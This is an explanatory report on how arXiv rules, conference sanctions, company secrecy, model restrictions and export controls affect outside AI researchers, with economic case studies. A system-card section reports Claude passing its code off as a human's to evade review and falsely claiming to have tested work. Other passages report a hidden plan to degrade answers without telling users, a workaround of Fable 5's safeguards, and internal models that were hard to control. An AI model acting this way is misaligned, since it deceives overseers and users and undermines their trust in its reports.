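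Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this reasoning by running two existing detectors, including a commercial program called Pangram, on the titles and abstracts of papers that arXiv had posted. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43 per cent of computer science reviews and position papers as machine-written, compared with 23 per cent of other papers, which supports arXiv's reasoning. But other papers were so much more numerous that they made up about 26,800 of the flagged papers, while reviews and position papers made up about 4,800. A ban that worked perfectly would therefore have removed only 15 per cent of the papers Pangram flagged.

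The flags overstate the number of papers written entirely by a machine. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of the flagged papers, it flagged only 58 per cent of them again. Many authors had apparently used AI only for the abstract, and some of them may have been polishing their English. The count also doesn't establish whether the rule was sensible, because moderators may find a bad review harder to recognise than a bad experiment. In that case, removing a small number of reviews could save a lot of work.

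The rule affects some subjects far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49 per cent of papers in Computers and Society as reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4 per cent in Computer Vision. By topic, the share was 60 per cent for safety research and 34 per cent for education. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. That is an upper limit, since authors can still post a paper once a journal or conference has accepted it, but the delay matters in a fast-moving debate. Much criticism of the AI industry appears in position papers. A critic without a laboratory could once post one on arXiv within days but must now persuade reviewers first, which makes arXiv less useful as a way around the conferences.

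### Finding an endorser

Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, as well as an email address at a recognised university or research institute. Previously, the email address was enough. In a report that Library Learning Space (2026) reposted, Wijers said the aim was mostly to "discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

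An arXiv endorser should know the author or look at the paper, and make sure that it suits the field and that the author understands the basics, but does not have to check that the paper is correct. Endorsement takes a few minutes for a doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv every month. Some students may not need to ask, because arXiv may automatically endorse mathematics authors who have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*.

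A student at a university where nobody posts on arXiv has to ask strangers for an endorsement. arXiv suggests contacting researchers whose papers the student has cited, but tells people not to email large numbers of possible endorsers. Busy researchers have little reason to answer. The endorsement rule therefore favours people who already know an insider. The Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 had a similar advantage, since they got their computing through an acquaintance. The rule is probably hardest on regions that have produced few AI papers and so have few potential endorsers.

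The new rule changed less for researchers without a university, because they had already needed an endorser. *Open Letter* (2026) is a complaint from one of them, who had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to the letter, arXiv's support staff replied "we cannot make exceptions" and said they kept no list of endorsers beyond what was on the website. The researcher had proposed that arXiv hold papers without an endorser in a provisional queue and review them itself, but this would take staff time that arXiv lacks. The letter is one person's account of an exchange between 11 and 16 January, days before the new rule, so it concerns the older requirement. Still, it shows what newcomers at little-known universities now face.

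### The English requirement

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required authors to submit papers in English or supply a full English translation. Before that, an English abstract was enough. arXiv's stated reasons were that moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read and that papers in English reach more people. Free translation software had also become good enough to make the requirement seem reasonable.

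More than 45 people posted objections within weeks, a record according to what arXiv's administrators told Physics Today. Many were French mathematicians. They argued that the policy made every other language second-class and raised another barrier to taking part in science, and some said they might stop using arXiv. Others offered to moderate papers in their own languages. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, replied that arXiv intended to accept more foreign-language papers, since moderators could now assess them. Wijers did not expect the rule to be permanent.

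Only about 1 per cent of submissions, or some 240 a month at the time, were not in English. The rule probably changes very little in AI, because the leading conferences have long worked in English and researchers who could not write in it were already at a disadvantage. The tools that made the rule possible may matter more than the rule itself, because someone who reads English well but writes it badly can now produce a fluent paper with a language model. They still have to be careful, because arXiv's next rule penalises authors who leave a model's mistakes in the text.

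### A year's ban

Thomas Dietterich, who organised the 2018 petition against a subscription journal, now chairs arXiv's computer science section. In May 2026 he announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. This includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a reminder to replace sample data with real results. Tay points out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Authors who do not follow him may therefore have learned of it late, though they were already responsible for everything in their papers.

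After the ban, authors must get their papers through peer review before posting them. But Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies only in some cases, depending on the offence, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. Publishing three papers is a light penalty for a large laboratory but could take an isolated researcher several years.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so a student could be banned for a year because of a colleague's carelessness. With a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the group to find and punish the member at fault, though it might suspend that person as well. Banning thousands of physicists over one bad reference would be absurd, but small teams do not get the same leniency.

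Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that some scholars thought arXiv's one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research, and noted that authors could appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Thousands of papers a year contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and then hear any appeal. If they punish only a few people, the rule will deter few others, and outsiders will have no way to tell whether staff chose fairly whom to punish.

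Richardson also pointed out that arXiv's original aim was to share papers quickly, not to check their quality. In AI, however, a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring its author status. As more people treat an arXiv paper as a credential, being kept off the site puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the limit covers all subjects together and includes rejected submissions, but not papers that a co-author submits.

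Few people working alone write more than two good papers a month, so the limit should rarely stop an honest outsider. It is even less of an obstacle to a big group. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. A laboratory with ten members could post 20 papers a month this way. Counting rejections towards the limit affects newcomers more, because they may misunderstand what moderators want the first time and need a second attempt.

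In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the author cap, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But the increase suggests that most submissions come from large numbers of people who each submit a little, in which case arXiv will have to rely on its other rules.

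### Whom arXiv turns away

Nobody outside arXiv can say whether these rules have mainly stopped fraud or newcomers. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions that arXiv had not posted, but did not get it. They also tried to use public records to find out what kinds of authors wrote the reviews and position papers, but nine of the 20 author profiles they checked by hand had errors, mostly because the database had merged people with similar names.

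Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, did have access to rejected papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv and three other sites. It counted references whose titles matched nothing in the main databases, and used the increase since 2022 to estimate how many references language models had invented. By August 2025, this was about 0.4 per cent of references on arXiv. Among 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, the rate was 2.2 per cent, 4.5 times the rate among accepted papers. The moderators therefore disproportionately reject the worse papers, even though they do not systematically check references. But an estimated 79 per cent of the invented references were in papers the moderators accepted.

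The paper does not report who wrote the rejected manuscripts, but it does describe who writes papers with invented references, and these people are most at risk from the one-year ban. On arXiv, the last-named authors on such papers had published 62 per cent fewer papers by 2022 than those on similar papers from the same time and field. They also tended to work alone or in small teams. A ban that arXiv applied fairly would therefore still fall mostly on newcomers and small groups, because they make this mistake more often. An experienced author is more likely to notice that a reference doesn't exist, and a large team has more people to check.

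By 2025, researchers who cited invented papers were publishing about as much as those who didn't. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models helped these researchers catch up but also led to more errors. If so, arXiv is restricting tools that had begun to narrow one gap between insiders and outsiders. Some of the catching up would have happened anyway, though, because people who had published little by 2022 include many students who were just starting out.

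Loose gatekeeping can also worsen inequality. When a language model invents a paper and attributes it to a real scientist, that scientist tends to be eminent. The scientists credited with invented papers had 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than those in comparable real references, and they more often had male names. Zhao and colleagues found signs that the real references in papers containing invented ones also favoured prominent authors. This resembles Merton's Matthew effect, except that the undeserved credit comes from a language model. An unknown researcher gains less from posting a paper on arXiv if other authors ask language models what to cite.

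### Sanctions

arXiv's rules at least depend on what an author does. The NeurIPS handbook of March 2026 barred people because of where they worked, and until the organisers apologised, it pointed to more restrictions than they had to enforce. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

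The conference still has a narrower rule. Its handbook now links to the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies, and the organisers say this matches their practice in earlier years and that of other international conferences. They welcome submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals", which still excludes anyone at an institution on the list. Hiding authors' names does not help these researchers, because the organisers exclude them before review. Tan Zhi Xuan, who had refused to review for the conference, welcomed the correction but still objected to academic publishing being "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

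Some researchers suggested moving the NeurIPS foundation, and not just the conference, out of the United States. That could free the foundation from some of its obligations, but its American organisers and reviewers would still have to follow US law, so the move might achieve less than its supporters hope.

In 2004 the US government reversed its position on a similar question. The Treasury had ruled that American journals needed its permission to edit papers by researchers in countries under a trade embargo, because it considered correcting a paper a service to its author. The reversal allowed journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large professional society, to go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

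In 2004 the government relaxed its own rule, which benefited every American journal, whereas in 2026 NeurIPS corrected its mistake about what the government required, without any change to the requirement itself. The earlier ruling also concerned whole countries, while the current list names particular people and organisations, and the government may have stronger reasons to single out some of them. Yasser Roudi, the Iranian-born professor who has never attended NeurIPS, thought the handbook should at least have told researchers whether the organisers had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

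## What do AI companies and governments withhold from outside researchers?

AI companies decide whether their staff may submit papers to conferences or arXiv, so reviewers and moderators never see the work a company holds back. Companies separately decide who may use their models. In June 2026, outsiders learned that a government can also cut off their access to a model overnight.

### Unpublished methods

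In *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its own researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer now. Li asked what would have happened if Google had kept that design to itself. Google did publish it, but may withhold the next such design.

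A six-month publication delay is longer than the three or four months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones, on Epoch AI's averages. By the time outsiders can read a paper, competitors may have already worked out the idea or moved past it. The evidence for the delays comes from unnamed staff, though, and those whose papers were delayed had the most reason to talk. Companies on their own wrote fewer of the most-cited papers in 2024 than in 2022, but secrecy is only one possible reason for the drop.

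The documents that companies release with their models give evidence of what they withhold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long when it came out in June, but its account of how Anthropic trained the model takes up less than a page. Anthropic mentions "a proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by further training to shape the model's behaviour. The passage omits the number of weights and the amount of compute, and it describes no method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The September card for the next version, Fable 5.1, has nearly the same wording.

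When a company doesn't document its methods, outside researchers can see that a model has improved but not why. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called Fable 5 a remarkable leap. He could only repeat the common view that it came from many small advances, because Anthropic had not documented them. With GPT-2, by contrast, outside researchers had a paper on the method to work from.

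Most of the 319 pages are about how the model behaves. Anthropic describes one case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another in which it said it had tested work when it hadn't. A safety researcher without any compute can learn from such examples. They are much less useful to someone who wants to build a competing model, which is presumably one reason Anthropic publishes them.

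### Using the model instead

Outside researchers who can't read how a model was made may still be able to use it in their work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to match the best human expert with less than half the compute. Access to a strong model is therefore a research input, like access to a telescope. A group with access can run fewer experiments, or try more ideas on the same chips.

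The strongest model may also be much better than the next one. Anthropic's product page for its November model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports scores on a benchmark of scientific research tasks of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2, 58.7 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also recommends Fable 5.2 for machine learning research, saying it can run ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed) and keep improving a score "without much pushing".

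Even a strong AI assistant does not replace a researcher. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to be well below its senior researchers, and saw no sign that AI had doubled the pace of its progress for any sustained period. If that was right, outsiders who lost access to the model lost a useful tool but could continue their work without it. Some readers distrust these assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for the section on the risk of AI speeding up AI development in a review of the November system card.

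When researchers rely on someone else's model, the owner can change it in the middle of an experiment.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that separate AI systems would check each request for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil Claude into a competing model. Flagged requests would go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice.

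The announcement left out a fourth restriction, which appeared only in the system card. When someone asked for help developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic planned to adjust the model or its instructions to make the answer worse, without telling the user. The restriction applied to work such as designing AI chips, building systems that train a model across many machines, and preparing the first and largest stage of training.

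Anthropic cited safety as its reason, saying it worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that were as risky as its own but might lack comparable safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic also pointed out that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical limit would stop the developers most willing to break that rule.

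Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, but the share could be large for some users. If one request in 1,000 came from people who build large models, and all the affected requests were theirs, the limit would apply to 30 per cent of their requests. The estimate therefore supports Anthropic's claim that most customers would never meet the limit, but gives little indication of how much it would affect the few researchers it was aimed at.

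Critics noticed the passage within hours, and Goldman collected their objections. Lambert was appalled to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". In his newsletter, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict hacking and biology openly, even if the filters were frustrating, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. He sees a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user as an example of misaligned AI.

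Jeremy Howard wrote that Anthropic allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research but had said it would sabotage others who tried, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He had warned about this feedback loop in 2023. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said the limit would hinder people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

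Anthropic soon met Lambert's objection by telling users when it restricted them. This didn't resolve Howard's objection, because researchers who were told about the limit still had to work under it. But Howard's objection holds only if the limit slowed other developers appreciably, and nobody had measured whether it did. If Fable 5 was as far below human researchers as Anthropic believed, the limit would have hindered outsiders very little, and it would have given the world little protection.

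Hidden limits, whatever their size, can mislead researchers. Someone testing how well Fable 5 designs a training system would unknowingly record the score of a deliberately weakened model. A student whose experiment failed could not tell whether the idea or the model's advice was at fault. These are predictions. None of the critics Goldman quoted described an experiment that had failed for this reason, but they had had barely a day to find one.

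### The apology

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It gave a partly technical explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that users can probe a limit they can see, so a visible limit has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden limit more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few mistakes.

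By 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card. Fable 5 would now pass flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, as it did for hacking and biology. Anthropic also warned that the filter might flag more harmless requests by mistake. The change made the limit visible but may also have broadened it, and it probably affected some researchers whom the hidden limit would not have.

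Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be better to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert credited Anthropic for acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust. Anthropic kept the restriction and did not change its reason for it.

### What Anthropic says about Fable 5.2

Five months later, the limit on frontier development was easy to miss. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the model as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The product page lists safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry next to its recommendation of the model for machine learning research. Neither mentions the limit. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 had also named only biology and cybersecurity as examples.

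The limit is still in place and applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The limit covers "a narrow set" of tasks, and the examples are distributed training systems, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips. The first stage of training was among the examples in June but is no longer listed. Since both lists only give examples, Anthropic may or may not have narrowed the rule.

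Flagged requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback used in June. Researchers can also try Opus 5.5, which did very well in *TasteVal*, unless its own filters block the request. They therefore lose less than they would from a plain refusal. But the filters scan everything the model processes, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a folder of training code could trigger them.

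Researchers also pay for some of these refusals. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says the company charges for requests it blocks under the frontier development rule, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The guide says Anthropic measures few false positives in that category, but acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the rule. Anthropic does not charge when it blocks a request about hacking before the model has answered. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words), a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of code would cost only 80 cents, plus the price of the answer from Opus.

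Anthropic's description of the rule's purpose has also shifted. In the system card, Anthropic's concern was that other developers might lack safeguards. In the guide for developers, the rule covers requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A heading in the June card already called these measures "competitive use safeguards". A company can sincerely fear that its rivals are careless and also prefer not to help them. But a rule meant only for safety would presumably make an exception for a rival with good safeguards, and Anthropic does not mention such an exception.

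Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for verification and get fewer restrictions. Anthropic's help page and product page describe no equivalent for people who study how to train large models, and a researcher whose requests keep getting blocked can only send feedback.

### Biology and benchmarks

The biology limit kept far more research away from Fable 5 than the limit that caused the outcry did. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. In August it reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Virology and toxicology remained restricted, and Anthropic still advises professional biologists and drug developers against relying on Fable models.

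Biologists complained less loudly than AI researchers, perhaps because Anthropic had told them about the limit from the start. The cut also shows that a restriction can be much too broad at first even when the danger is real. In Anthropic's tests, three teams of general biologists used Mythos 5 on a plant disease problem, and two of them beat every team with specialists. The result suggests how much a biologist at a small university had to gain from the model, and why Anthropic was afraid of who else might use it.

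Independent testers ran into the filters too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Most testers used Anthropic's developer interface, where a flagged request produced no answer unless they had set up a fallback. They had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get. They could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

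This effect on research is documented but undramatic. Outsiders could still evaluate the model, but they had to do more work, and two careful groups could publish different scores for the same model.

### The directive of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public. The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

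The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

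Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If Anthropic is right, the directive denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

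Anthropic also complained about the procedure. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that was transparent and "grounded in technical facts". AI researchers had made a similar complaint about Anthropic earlier that week, when it restricted them on safety grounds without disclosing it.

The directive affected researchers more equally in practice than it would have as written. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, an American professor in California lost access to Fable 5 along with a professor in Kenya. With a working nationality check, the American would have kept access, while the professor in Kenya and many foreign nationals in California would have lost it. Many computer science doctoral students come from abroad, so a laboratory that followed the directive exactly would have had to let some students use the model and forbid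 it to others working beside them.

Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the hundred or so US organisations that Evans described. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter, which ended the licence requirement for exports and for "deemed" exports, meaning the sharing of controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still arranging with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

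Researchers who regained access to Fable 5 found it slightly more restrictive. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce".

### Early looks for the government

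The directive followed an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to show their most powerful models to the US government before anyone else. Participation is voluntary, and the threshold for which models count is classified. After the dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards. The government now gets access to a new frontier model first, followed by vetted partners, while most researchers have to wait until the general public gets it.

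OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without a directive. This delayed outsiders' access but took away nothing they already had. Still, a request protects outsiders less than it might seem to. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that a government can require what companies now offer voluntarily. After Anthropic lost its best model overnight, another company might not feel free to refuse.

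RUSI's main objection is that outsiders cannot see the criteria. The European Union can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, but it does so under a published law. RUSI also notes that under a European code of practice, independent evaluators, the outside groups that test whether models are safe, should have "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term. Some security researchers do not understand what kind of access companies have given them.

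RUSI expects the American measures to widen the gap between AI "haves and have-nots" and to push other countries towards open-weight models or projects of their own. Latin America has Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia has SEA-LION. Both projects existed before the directive, so they show that countries already wanted independence, but they aren't evidence that the June shutdown increased the demand.

### China's draft controls

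Countries that turn to Chinese models may find that China's government restricts access too. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

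Outside researchers would keep the open-weight models they already have, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but they could lose access to future ones. New open-source exports would need a simplified licence, which is easier to get than an ordinary one but which an official could still refuse. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. A Chinese company already leaning towards closed releases, as Alibaba was in April, might also use the licence requirement as an excuse to stop releasing open models.

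All this is a forecast based on a draft list. So far, only the paperwork has changed. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The US directive cut off access to a model that customers could use online but could not download. China's draft would restrict the technology itself, including the ability to run a model on one's own machines, but not online use. The US approach would do more to hinder foreign researchers who want to ask a model questions, while China's would do more to hinder those who want to study its internals.

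### How long outsiders went without

The restrictions on Anthropic's models differed greatly in how long they lasted and how much they took away.

| Restriction | In force | What outside researchers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only selected partners could use Mythos-class models | April to 9 June 2026 | Any use of the new class of model |
| Hidden limit on frontier development | 9 June to about 11 June | Full-strength answers on a few topics, without being told |
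| US export directive | 12 to 30 June | Any use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Broad biology limit on Fable 5 | 9 June to 6 August | Fable 5's answers on most of biology and chemistry |
| Visible limit on frontier development | From about 11 June, still in force in November | Fable's answers on a few topics, with Opus instead |

The export directive was the most dramatic restriction but also one of the shortest, lasting 18 days. Few research projects can have depended on Fable 5, since it was three days old when the directive began, and researchers could still use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. In the earlier illustration of how a lead compounds, the directive would be a single delay, after which the lead stops growing.

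The two months before the launch were also a single delay, but it did not affect everyone equally. Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos-class models while almost everyone else waited. Its selected partners also had access, but they were mostly using it to defend software, so they probably gained little advantage in AI research.

The limit on frontier development comes closest to lasting exclusion, because it has applied to three successive models and does not apply to Anthropic's own researchers. But it is narrow, and researchers it blocks still get help from the next model down. Whether it widens Anthropic's lead depends on how much better Fable is than Opus at the tasks it covers, which benchmarks of general scientific work don't measure.

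Outside researchers could find out more than they have, because since June Anthropic's interface has labelled each refusal with the rule that caused it. Academic groups could pool their records to count how often the frontier rule stopped them, which they could not have done with the hidden limit. They could then give the same tasks to Fable through a colleague at Anthropic, or to a rival's best model, and compare the results.

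### Models that stay inside the company

A company can avoid these arguments about filters by never releasing the model. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests.

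Official documents show only a little of what companies and governments withhold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on unreleased models and refers to one system only as "Model 2". An outsider may learn from such a report that a model exists and how risky its makers think it is, without being able to check its abilities or dangers.

*TasteVal* gives a rough idea of how much this could disadvantage outsiders. If the best models' efficiency with experiments kept doubling every three months, and no other company released anything comparable, a researcher whose model was six months behind would need four times as much computing to get the same result, and one whose model was a year behind would need 16 times as much. The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, and by that measure a year's delay would put insiders ahead by a factor of only about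 1.8. The actual disadvantage would depend on whether the research was limited by computing or by ideas.

That calculation assumes that outsiders are merely late. They might fall further behind, because they could no longer distil the leader's newest models. They would also have trouble knowing how far behind they were, because every published estimate of the gap between open and closed models compares models that the public can use.

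No company has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but also that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, since its own staff and systems would still be exposed to it. Some of the employees thought training should stop altogether. In that case neither outsiders nor insiders would get new models, so the gap between them would at least stop growing.

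## What happened in other sciences when access was opened or closed?

The restrictions on Anthropic's models are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on outsiders' research. Economists have studied older cases in other sciences, when researchers suddenly gained or lost access to laboratory mice, satellite images, journals or books. These cases provide better evidence than AI does so far on whether outsiders use access when they get it and whether it helps weaker researchers more than strong ones.

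### Difference in differences

If scientists cite papers about a research tool more often after a company opens access to it, the tool may simply have been growing more popular already. To account for this, most of these studies use a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a similar but unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same years.

| Average citations per paper per year | Before | After | Change |
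|---|---|---|---|
| Papers about the freed tool | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Papers about a similar tool | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Papers about the similar tool gained two citations without any change in access. Papers about the freed tool would probably also have gained two, reaching 12, if access had not changed. They reached 15, so the estimated effect of opening access is three citations a year, or 25 per cent.

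This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. Economists can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The policy may also lead scientists to switch from one tool to the other. The comparison group then loses citations, which makes the estimate too high.

### DuPont's mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research. Onco mice carry inserted genes that make them prone to cancer or other diseases. The Cre-lox method lets a scientist switch off a gene in a single tissue or organ. DuPont wanted academics to sign a licence, report their progress every year and limit informal exchanges of mice with colleagues. It also claimed a share of the revenue from any resulting product.

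Very few universities signed. Some scientists got Cre-lox mice from colleagues, who often expected co-authorship in return. Onco mice were easier to find, because in 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds research mice, announced that he would supply them without a licence. But anyone who used them risked a lawsuit, and making a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months.

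The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements with DuPont that gave academics easier access to Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. Researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used those citations to trace what happened after the agreements. They compared 130 mice covered by the agreements with 2,041 others, most of them "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it, so academics could get those mice easily throughout. Before the agreements, citation trends for the two groups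 were statistically indistinguishable.

The table gives the working paper's estimates of how much the agreements raised yearly citations after a lag of about two years, which allows time for new research to be published.

| Citations to the freed mice | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years after the gap | +22% |
| Later years | +43% |
| Cre-lox mice only | +47% |
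| Onco mice only | +27% |
| From senior authors who had cited the mouse before | +13% (not significant) |
| From senior authors new to the mouse | +38% |
| From institutions that had cited the mouse before | +13% |
| From institutions new to the mouse | +27% |

The average mouse paper got about three citations from new senior authors for every one from a returning author. At that ratio, newcomers supplied roughly 90 per cent of the extra citations. This figure is approximate because the averages cover all the mice, not just the freed ones.

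A newcomer here is anyone new to a particular mouse, even a Harvard professor who switched to a Cre-lox mouse. The result therefore shows that researchers whom DuPont's licence had kept from using these mice started using them once it was gone, but not that those researchers worked at poorer universities.

The agreements also changed what people studied. Papers about a mouse usually introduce fewer new subject keywords over time. That decline continued for knock-out mice, but the number of new keywords rose again for the mice freed by the agreements. Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, gained citations mainly in basic science journals. Onco mice gained them in applied journals, presumably because DuPont's claims had mattered most to scientists close to a product. This is good evidence for the fifth premise of the argument against gatekeeping, that whoever controls a tool also steers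 the research. DuPont steered it without choosing anyone's topic, and Li thought OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-3.

The effect nearly doubled over time, as it would if each new line of research led to others. That would support the fourth premise, that a lead compounds. But the effect may have grown only because scientists were slow to start using the mice.

### Landsat

The mouse study doesn't show whether researchers with little money gain from access, but a study of satellite images comes closer. From 1985 to 1995, a private operator sold images from Landsat, NASA's series of Earth-observing satellites, for $4,400 each and forbade buyers to share them. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed about six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to much less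 if a colleague already had some of them.

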